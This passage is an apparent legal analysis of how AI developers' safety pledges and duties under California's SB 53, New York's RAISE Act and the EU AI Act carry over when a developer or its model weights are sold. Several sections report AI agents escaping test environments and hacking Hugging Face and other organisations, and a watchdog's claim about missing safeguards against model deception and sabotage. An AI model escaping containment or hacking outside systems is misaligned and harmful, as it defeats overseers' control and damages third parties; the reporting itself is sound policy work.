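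Users could reasonably read "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" to mean the business they know rather than the legal entity registered in Delaware, and a regulator assessing a deception claim would ask how ordinary customers understood the words. Even on that reading, it isn't clear when the business ends. Anthropic's customers would probably say the company was still alive if the buyer kept the Claude name and the staff, but they might not if it kept only the weights and a few engineers.

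Few people could enforce the promise under either reading, because it is not addressed to anyone in particular and deleting a model rarely causes anyone a provable financial loss. A buyer would still have practical reasons to keep the promise. Anthropic described storage as "small and low-cost", and deleting old models could undo any reassurance the promise gives to newer ones.

The promise also conflicted with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in November 2025, the company might have had to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. If Larch copied both promises, Corvin could cite safety as its reason for deleting an old model.

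### Notice before a model is switched off

Customers who run their business on a model need time to replace it. A developer may promise them a notice period in a contract or just announce a retirement date on its website, and the difference matters most when the developer is sold.

Suppose the hospital's contract requires Larch to give six months' notice before withdrawing a version of its model. That duty transfers with the rest of the contract, as does the duty to run the safety tests. If Corvin took over the contract and switched the model off after a week, the hospital could claim the cost of an emergency replacement, but a court probably wouldn't order Corvin to keep the model running.

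If the six months appear only on Larch's help page, Corvin can change the page, and a customer would have to argue that the change was unfair or deceptive. The answer may be different if the customer's contract makes the page part of the agreement, so customers should check for such a clause, and for exceptions, before a sale. For example, an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for business customers let xAI close an account immediately if it found a violation.

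Contracts can also end because the customer is sold. OpenAI supplied models to Cursor under a custom agreement that gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. On August 28, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it would wind down the contract and proposed to cut off access on November 12, 76 days later, which it said was the maximum notice the contract provided. It said it was ending the contract because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It also said it would not give Cursor its future models.

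The notice period was a term of OpenAI's contract with Cursor. Developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor were not parties to that contract, so for them the November date was only an announcement. OpenAI said it would support their transition but did not say how. By December 3 it had reversed the plan under a new deal with SpaceX, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). Grok Build is SpaceX's new name for Cursor.

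The hospital could ask for a similar clause in its contract with Larch, letting it leave if Corvin or anyone else takes control. It could also ask Larch for a copy of the weights and a licence to run them on its own computers if Larch or a later owner withdraws the model. It would need staff who could run the model, but it wouldn't have to rely on being given notice of a withdrawal.

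## Who owes the duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act after a sale?

The hospital can bargain with Larch for protection, but the people a dangerous model might harm usually have no contract with its developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly fill this gap. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

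SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a state can enforce a commitment like "we will pause training" even if no customer or shareholder could. But both laws cover whoever trained the model, so a buyer that buys only the weights and trains nothing probably owes no duty under either.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) applies to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies under the same control.

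A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside testing and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk.

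SB 53 lets the developer decide how strict its framework is, so a new owner can loosen it. If Corvin buys Larch's shares on June 1 and Larch's new board deletes the pause clause on June 2, Larch has until July 2 to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A statement such as "We have adopted our parent company's approach" might be enough.

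Larch would have less freedom if its framework committed it to publishing amendments before they took effect, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. SB 53 requires Larch to comply with its framework, including any such commitment, so dropping the pause on June 2 and publishing the change in July would arguably break the law.

SB 53's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking the penalty. The attorney general might still sue that developer under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws.

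### Selling a model can count as deploying it

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Larch does this when it transfers its weights to Corvin in an asset purchase or licenses them in a licence-and-hire deal. If Larch has never released the model before, it must publish a report on the model no later than the handover.

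If Larch is large, it must also explain in its framework how it reviews risks and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model. Suppose the framework bars Larch from deploying any model that can help build biological weapons until Larch has blocked requests for that help. Selling the unprotected weights would break that rule, and the attorney general could seek a penalty from Larch. The framework can therefore restrict the sale even if it doesn't bind Corvin afterwards.

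SB 53 makes an exception for providing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A sale to a buyer that planned to finish training an incomplete model would probably qualify. The question doesn't come up in a share purchase, at least on the day of the sale, because Larch keeps the model.

### Three buyers of the same model

Suppose Larch trained its model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and has already released it. Three companies that have never trained a frontier model each offer to buy the weights in an asset purchase. Corvin would only run the model for customers. Dunlin would fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) using 2×10^25 operations. Egret would run it while training its own new model with 2×10^26 operations.

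Corvin hasn't trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer in the ordinary meaning of the term. It doesn't need a framework, and it can drop every safeguard Larch promised without breaching SB 53. Larch is still a frontier developer because it trained the model, but it no longer controls it.

This leaves a gap in incident reporting. Suppose thieves steal the weights from Corvin's servers and use the model in an attack that kills a patient. If they had stolen the weights from Larch, Larch would have had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, but Corvin has no such duty. Larch may learn of the theft only from the news, and could argue that the model is no longer one of "its frontier models". Members of the public can file reports, but the state doesn't have to review them.

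The attorney general could point out that the legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, and that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing and deploying a model as well as developing one. But a court would still have to treat a company that bought a model as a person who trained it, and the law's definition of a frontier developer gives little reason to do so.

Whether SB 53 covers Dunlin depends on whose computing counts. The definition requires that "the person has used" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and Dunlin has used only a fifth of that amount. But SB 53 also adds the original training run to any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That brings the total for Dunlin's version of the model to 3.2×10^26 operations, and Dunlin did the last part of the training.

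Counting only Dunlin's own operations fits the definition better. Under the other reading, any student who fine-tuned an openly released frontier model on one computer would be a frontier developer, although the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such rule, and Dunlin would have been below that threshold anyway.

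Even if only Dunlin's own operations count, it could cross the threshold gradually. Five rounds of fine-tuning of the same size would bring it to exactly 10^26 operations, and a sixth would take it past the threshold.

Egret becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training its new model, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training and intends to use enough computing power. Its duties extend to "its frontier models". Egret now owns Larch's old model, which meets the definition of a frontier model regardless of who trained it. Egret therefore probably has to report incidents involving the old model and, if Egret is large, cover it in its framework. Egret could argue that "its" means only the models it trained, but SB 53 contains no such limit. A buyer that already trains models of this size, such as OpenAI, would be in the same position from the day of the purchase.

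### Mergers and hired staff

A merger could bring even Corvin under SB 53. Corvin would argue that a merger gives it Larch's property, debts and duties, but not Larch's history of having trained a model. The attorney general would answer that training the model gave Larch continuing duties, and that Delaware law passes a merged company's duties to the surviving company. Otherwise, a developer could escape SB 53 by merging into an empty shell company each time it finished a model.

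The attorney general has the better argument, especially since courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, but no court appears to have ruled on the question. A share purchase is simpler because Larch is still the person who trained the model.

In a licence-and-hire deal, the researchers who move may lose some legal protection. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 itself. Employees can enforce this ban themselves. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

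If Corvin hires Larch's safety team but has never trained a frontier model, Corvin is not a frontier developer. Its new staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. That law might give little protection to a researcher who warned that Corvin was running a dangerous but legal service.

### A purchase can make a small developer large

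Larch is a frontier developer, but its 2026 revenue of $60 million is too low to make it a large one. Corvin's revenue that year was $9 billion. If Corvin buys Larch's shares on March 1, 2027, the two become affiliates and SB 53 adds their revenues together. Larch may then have to publish and follow a framework, even though its model and its own revenue are unchanged.

It isn't clear when that duty begins. A large frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. On one reading, the state adds up the 2026 revenue of Larch and its current affiliates, so Larch qualifies on March 1. On the other, the state counts only the affiliates Larch had in 2026, which was none, so Larch would not qualify until January 1, 2028, ten months after the sale.

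Counting current affiliates makes more sense. The revenue test is meant to identify developers with money, as SB 53's reference elsewhere to "well-resourced" developers confirms, and Larch has Corvin's money from the day the deal closes. But SB 53 has no grace period, so Larch would need a compliant framework by then. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, gave a developer 90 days after it first qualified as large to arrange an annual audit.

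The effects of the two readings reverse if Corvin later sells Larch to its founders. If only current affiliates count, Larch stops being large on the day of the sale. If the previous year's affiliates count, Larch remains large until the end of the following calendar year, because Corvin was its affiliate for part of the year of the sale.

SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their training. After buying Larch's shares, Corvin could move the weights to a sister company that only runs models for customers. The sister company has trained nothing, so it would be in the same position as a buyer that only runs the model. Larch would still be a large frontier developer, but it might have no model and little money to pay a penalty. Its creditors might challenge the transfer, but SB 53 doesn't prohibit it.

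### New York's transfer clause

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), defined a "large developer" as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. If that person transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer".

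This would have covered Corvin even if it only ran the model. Before deploying the model, Corvin would have had to adopt a written safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. It could not have deployed the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a chemical weapon. A first violation could have cost up to $10 million, and each later one up to $30 million.

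Sellers and buyers could have avoided the clause fairly easily. If Larch had kept any rights in the model, such as the right to use an archive copy for research, Corvin would not have become the large developer. The clause would not have applied to a licence-and-hire deal either, because Larch would have kept its rights.

The early version of the bill also required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and if this would frustrate the recovery of penalties. That provision might have covered Corvin's transfer of the weights to a sister company, but the legislature dropped it before passing the bill.

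Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amending bill, introduced in January 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026), became law in March. It replaced the whole text with one modelled on SB 53, including the same definition of a frontier developer, and dropped the transfer clause. It also lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

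Corvin's lawyers would argue that legislators who delete a rule about buyers mean to exclude buyers from the law. The state could reply that the legislators replaced the whole text to match California's, so the deletion isn't evidence of what they intended for buyers. Even if the state is right about the legislators' reasons, it would still have to find words in the new text that cover Corvin.

The most promising wording is in New York's definition of a "person", which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If Corvin had paid for Larch's training run and planned all along to take over the model, the state could argue that the two companies together were the person who trained it. That argument wouldn't work against a buyer that appeared after training finished.

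### The new filing requirement

The amended act mentions sales only in its disclosure rules. Under section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement filed with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, or 50% or more of a publicly traded one. The developer must renew it every two years, after any material change, and "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

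After a share purchase, Larch still owns the model but must renew its filing because its list of owners has changed. If Larch merges into Corvin, Corvin owns the model and must file if it inherits Larch's status.

After an asset purchase, it is possible that no company has to file a statement. Larch, the seller, doesn't need to because it no longer operates the model, and Corvin, the buyer, doesn't need to if it has trained nothing, because it is then not a large frontier developer. If Egret were the buyer, it would have to file if it was a large frontier developer. The requirement therefore works best for buyers that already have duties under the act, and may miss those that have none.

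Another part of section 1428 sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without the required disclosure. The state could argue that the penalty applies to Corvin. But only large frontier developers have to file, and the act doesn't define a large frontier model. If the state won, Corvin would have to submit a form and pay a share of the office's costs, but it still wouldn't need a safety framework.

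This is how the three buyers compare, assuming in the last column that Larch keeps no rights in the model:

| Buyer | Asset purchase under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Larch merges into the buyer, same laws | Asset purchase under New York's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvin, which only runs the model | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Dunlin, which fine-tunes it with 2×10^25 operations | Probably not covered, unless Larch's computing counts too | Probably covered | Covered |
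| Egret, which trains a new model with 2×10^26 operations | Covered once training starts, probably for both models | Covered | Covered |

Both states could still change these rules. New York's office can adopt rules and consider new reporting requirements, so it might ask sellers to name their buyers. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California makes as it begins to implement the law. But the department can only advise, and the legislature would have to amend the definitions.

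### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first to pose a high cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

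OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

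If Corvin bought Larch's shares, it could inherit the same kind of dispute and have to defend wording that Larch's staff wrote, possibly after those staff had left. If the framework was ambiguous, Corvin would do better to publish a clearer version before Larch's next release than to explain afterwards what Larch had meant.

SB 53 was less useful after a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The 2025 version of New York's bill had a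 broader definition that could include a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's definition.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued the company in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that he also accused it of obstructing his investigation.

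The title page of *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while failing to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

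The laws Bonta chose could matter more than SB 53 to a buyer like Corvin, because they apply regardless of who trained a model. If Corvin ran Larch's model so carelessly that its agents broke into other companies' computers, the attorney general could bring the same kind of case against Corvin. He would have to prove that Corvin had misled people, acted unlawfully or unfairly, or created a nuisance, which is harder than comparing a company's conduct with its published framework.

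### Federal pre-emption and the federal bills

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress to oppose this (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)), and Congress passed the defence bill without it.

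In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. If courts blocked SB 53's framework rules, or Congress pre-empted them without replacing them, Larch's framework would become voluntary again. Corvin would then face only the kinds of private claims and consumer-protection cases that were possible before 2026.

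Three newer federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from Transformer, a news site that covers AI. None had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. For buyers, it matters whether each duty or power applies to training, releasing or possessing a model.

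Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If the requirement applies to whoever releases the model, Corvin would need approval to launch a model that Larch had trained but never released. If it applies only to the developer, the bill would raise the same question as SB 53. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a buyer would mainly have to consider the government's power to block its model.

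The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. If "developer" means only the company that trained the model, someone injured by Corvin's service might have to sue Larch, which might already have paid the sale money to its shareholders and dissolved.

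## Who is the provider under the EU AI Act after a sale?

Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on whether it is the model's provider, whereas in California and New York they depend on whether it has trained a large enough model. Article 3 defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as whoever develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges for the model. The location of the company's offices doesn't matter either (Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

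Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Any later supply is only "making available". Larch can therefore place its model on the EU market only once, and it has usually done so before the sale to Corvin. If Corvin buys the weights and sells the same model as Corvin One, it is hard to say that Corvin placed it on the market. Yet Larch could hardly keep performing a provider's duties without the weights.

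### What a provider has to do

Under Article 53, the provider of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

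Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and hacking. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Larch's model took 3×10^26 operations, 30 times the EU threshold.

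These duties continue after release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and lasting as long as people use it, and providers must assess systemic risk throughout. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

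### What the guidelines leave out

In the Commission's examples, a company that develops a model and places it on the market is the provider, even if it uploads the model to a site that someone else runs. A company that pays another firm to develop a model and then launches it is also the provider. When a consortium commissions a model, its coordinator is usually the provider.

None of the guidelines' examples involves a company that buys a model already on the market, and the guidelines have no rule for mergers. They refer readers to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU rules for products such as toys and machinery, for the meaning of placing on the market. The only passage they quote from it says that products that have had "important changes or overhauls" may count as new. This helps when a buyer alters a model, but not when it only changes the name on it.

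EU product law generally treats a distributor that sells someone else's product under its own brand as the manufacturer. Similarly, under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system already on the market, such as software that screens job applicants, becomes its provider. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains no such rule.

### Buyers who change the model

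The Commission has a test for "downstream modifiers", companies that alter someone else's model without acting on the provider's behalf. A modifier becomes the provider of the altered model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

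Dunlin, the buyer, fine-tunes the model with 2×10^25 operations. That is a fifth of the 10^26 threshold (a third of Larch's 3×10^26 operations), so Dunlin probably doesn't become a provider. It would if it used 1.2×10^26 operations.

The answer changes if Dunlin cannot be expected to know how much computing Larch used and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold then drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations, and Dunlin's fine-tuning is six times that. Dunlin should therefore get the figure from Larch before it signs the sale contract. If it doesn't ask, it would have to argue that the lower threshold doesn't apply because it should have known the figure.

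The amount of computing used is only an indicator, and it may be a poor one for safety. Dunlin could probably train the model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons using a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. If that significantly changed the systemic risk, the Commission could still call Dunlin a provider. But the Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark, and a buyer would cite that admission.

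Under Article 53, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. The guidelines don't limit the duties for models with systemic risk in this way. They require the modifier to notify the Commission and comply with those duties, so if Dunlin crossed the threshold, it would probably have to assess the whole model, not just its fine-tuning.

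### Larch's model in four deals

A share purchase changes the least. Larch has the same duties as before, and any further training it does counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however little computing it uses. Corvin's own supervision may change, however. Suppose Corvin already sells a chatbot built on Larch's model. Before the purchase, national authorities would normally supervise the chatbot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of supervising a system if its provider and the model's provider belong to "the same undertaking", meaning the same business group. After the purchase, the AI Office would therefore supervise the chatbot, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products.

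If Larch merges into Corvin, the Act doesn't specify who becomes the provider. Corvin could argue, as it might under SB 53, that it inherits Larch's duties but not its past acts, such as developing the model. Corvin would have little chance of persuading a court that a model still on sale had no provider.

An asset purchase with rebranding is the difficult case. Corvin's argument that it is not the provider fits the Act's wording better, because Corvin did not develop the model or have Larch develop it, and Larch had already placed the model on the market. Legislators also included a rebranding rule for high-risk systems but not for models.

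The Commission could reply that only Corvin can now test the model, secure the weights or fix a fault, and that Larch may soon dissolve. The Court of Justice gives a good deal of weight to a law's purpose. The Commission has also stretched the definition of provider before. Under its guidelines, if a developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company counts as the provider, although it didn't develop the model. The stated aim is for every general-purpose model in use in the EU to comply with the Act.

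The same reasoning would make Corvin the provider if Larch had kept its model out of Europe and Corvin launched it there. But if Larch sells unreleased weights to a buyer in Paris, the handover itself might make Larch the provider, because the guidelines count copying a model onto a customer's own computers as a way of placing it on the market. Larch would argue that selling a whole model outright differs from supplying it to a customer.

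If Larch licenses the model to Corvin, Larch remains the provider, even if Corvin also hires the people who ran Larch's tests. Corvin is responsible for the products it builds with the model. If Corvin pays Larch to develop a special version and launches it under Corvin's own name, Corvin is the provider of that version.

### The August 2027 deadline

Providers have had to comply with the model rules since August 2, 2025. For models they placed on the market before then, Article 111(3) gives them until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this extension to a model for its whole life.

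A share purchase or merger should not affect the extension, which depends on when the model reached the market, not on who owns the provider. If Larch launched its small model in May 2025 and Corvin buys Larch's shares in January 2027, Larch still has seven months to finish the paperwork.

If Corvin buys the model in an asset purchase and accepts that it became the provider by launching it under its own name, it has placed a model on the market after August 2025 and has no extension. If it claims the extension, it relies on Larch's launch, which suggests that Larch is still the provider. The July 2026 amendment gives Corvin some support by analogy. For high-risk systems, which have their own transition period, the amendment's preamble treats the first marketing of a type as decisive if the design stays the same. A buyer that modified the small model enough to become a provider would have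 to comply at once.

Corvin should also ask what records exist. Providers of older models don't have to retrain them, or gather information about past training if that would be a disproportionate burden. But they must disclose and justify any gaps, which Corvin would struggle to do without having seen the records.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. A provider that signs the Code sends the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, so a regulator then checks a document like Larch's voluntary framework.

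Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter. The preamble to the July 2026 amendment confirms that codes of practice give no presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

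Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether a signature to the Code passes to a buyer. After a share purchase, Larch is still a signatory for its own models, but its signature does not cover Corvin's other companies. After an asset purchase, Corvin has not signed the Code. A merger is less clear. Corvin might take over Larch's position under company law, but Larch signed as a provider, and Corvin may have several models of its own that it deliberately kept out of the Code. The Commission could hardly treat those models as covered by a signature Corvin never gave. Corvin would also find it awkward to claim a signatory's benefits for Larch's model while rejecting the Code for its others. It can avoid the dispute by telling the AI Office whether it intends to be a signatory.

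A buyer that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission expects it to report its measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. The buyer may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the longer text, lists these reports among the documents that providers submit through the EU's secure file-transfer system.

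If Larch had signed the Code and Corvin bought the weights and became the provider, Corvin could drop Larch's method of testing for biological risks, but it would have to convince the AI Office that its own method was adequate. Corvin would have less freedom than under SB 53, where a developer sets the standard in its own framework.

The Act originally allowed the Commission to extend the Code to companies that hadn't signed, by approving it through an implementing act that gave it general validity across the EU. The July 2026 amendment removed that power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect".

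### Fines for what the seller did

Suppose Larch fails to report a serious incident in October 2026, Corvin acquires it the next year, and the Commission finds out in 2028. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no rule on successors. Neither do the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which refer to fining "a specific provider" for conduct "carried out by that provider".

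The Court of Justice dealt with the same problem in *Modelo Continente* (2015). A Portuguese supermarket company had absorbed another retailer, and the labour inspectorate then fined it for the other retailer's earlier breaches of employment law. The Court held that the duty to pay passed with the merger, even though the fine was imposed later. Otherwise a company could escape a penalty by merging, and a buyer can protect itself by auditing the target or negotiating a warranty. The case was about an EU directive on mergers between companies in member states. If Larch and Corvin are both Delaware companies, the Commission would have to rely on Delaware's rule that the surviving company takes over liabilities, which has much the same effect.

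In *Skanska* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that companies that had bought members of a cartel were liable to the city of Vantaa, which had sued for the money it overpaid. Finnish asphalt companies had run the cartel from 1994 to 2002. The buyers acquired the shares of some members, wound those companies up and carried on their businesses. EU competition law applies to the "undertaking", an economic unit that can survive a change of legal form, and the Court found that the buyers were continuing the same undertakings.

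That doctrine has limits. In *Cascades* (2000), the Court refused to hold a company responsible for what two cartonboard makers had done in a cartel before it bought them, because both still existed and could be held responsible themselves. So even in competition law, a buyer of Larch's shares would not normally pay for Larch's earlier conduct. Larch itself would pay, out of a business that Corvin now owns.

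The reasoning in *Modelo Continente* should extend fairly easily to AI Act fines, because the Court treated a fine as an ordinary liability that passes in a merger. *Skanska* is harder to apply because the AI Act's model rules apply to a provider, which is a particular person or body. The July 2026 amendment refers to several providers within one undertaking, so legislators evidently didn't think "provider" and "undertaking" meant the same thing.

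The Commission would have its strongest case against a buyer that did what the Finnish companies did. If Corvin bought Larch's shares, moved the model to itself and dissolved Larch, nobody would be left to pay a fine. A court might well extend *Skanska* to prevent that. It would have less reason to do so if Larch had been independent of Corvin and sold it the weights at a fair price, and Larch's owners had dissolved the company later.

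The maximum fine is uncertain too, because it is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it is unclear whose turnover counts. Larch's turnover is $60 million, so its maximum would be €15 million. With Corvin's $9 billion, the maximum would be about $270 million. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court calculated the maximum from the turnover of the whole undertaking because the preamble to the data protection law pointed to the competition-law concept. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention undertakings. Larch would argue that only its own sales count after a share purchase, but Corvin could hardly argue after a merger that only Larch's sales count.

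Buyers may face the risk of a fine for a long time. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose one, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. If Larch's breach ended on October 1, 2026, a fine could come as late as October 2036, or later if the case spends time in the EU courts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules took effect on August 2, 2026. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the office now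 expects companies to have drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its chapters another way.

When enforcement began, the Commission also opened secure channels for people who work with providers of AI systems or models to report possible breaches (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A safety researcher who moves from Larch to Corvin could use these channels even if Corvin only sells a chatbot, whereas SB 53's whistleblower rules might not cover her.

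OpenAI and Anthropic have faced the closest scrutiny. The Commission is investigating both after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to go on to model evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The Commission has not announced a fine under the model rules.

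In these cases, it is disputed whether the Act covers testing before a model's release, and the answer could decide when a buyer's duties begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing beyond the Act. If they are right, Corvin could buy Larch's unreleased model and experiment on it for a year without any duties to the AI Office. However, the Commission's guidelines require notice of a powerful model within two weeks of the developer learning that it will cross the threshold, even before training ends. They also count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells.

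## What happened to the commitments of AI developers that were bought?

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. xAI had already signed the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and five weeks before the sale it had published a safety framework to comply with SB 53. The sale is an imperfect test of whether a voluntary pledge and two sets of legal duties bind a buyer, because Elon Musk controlled both companies before and after it.

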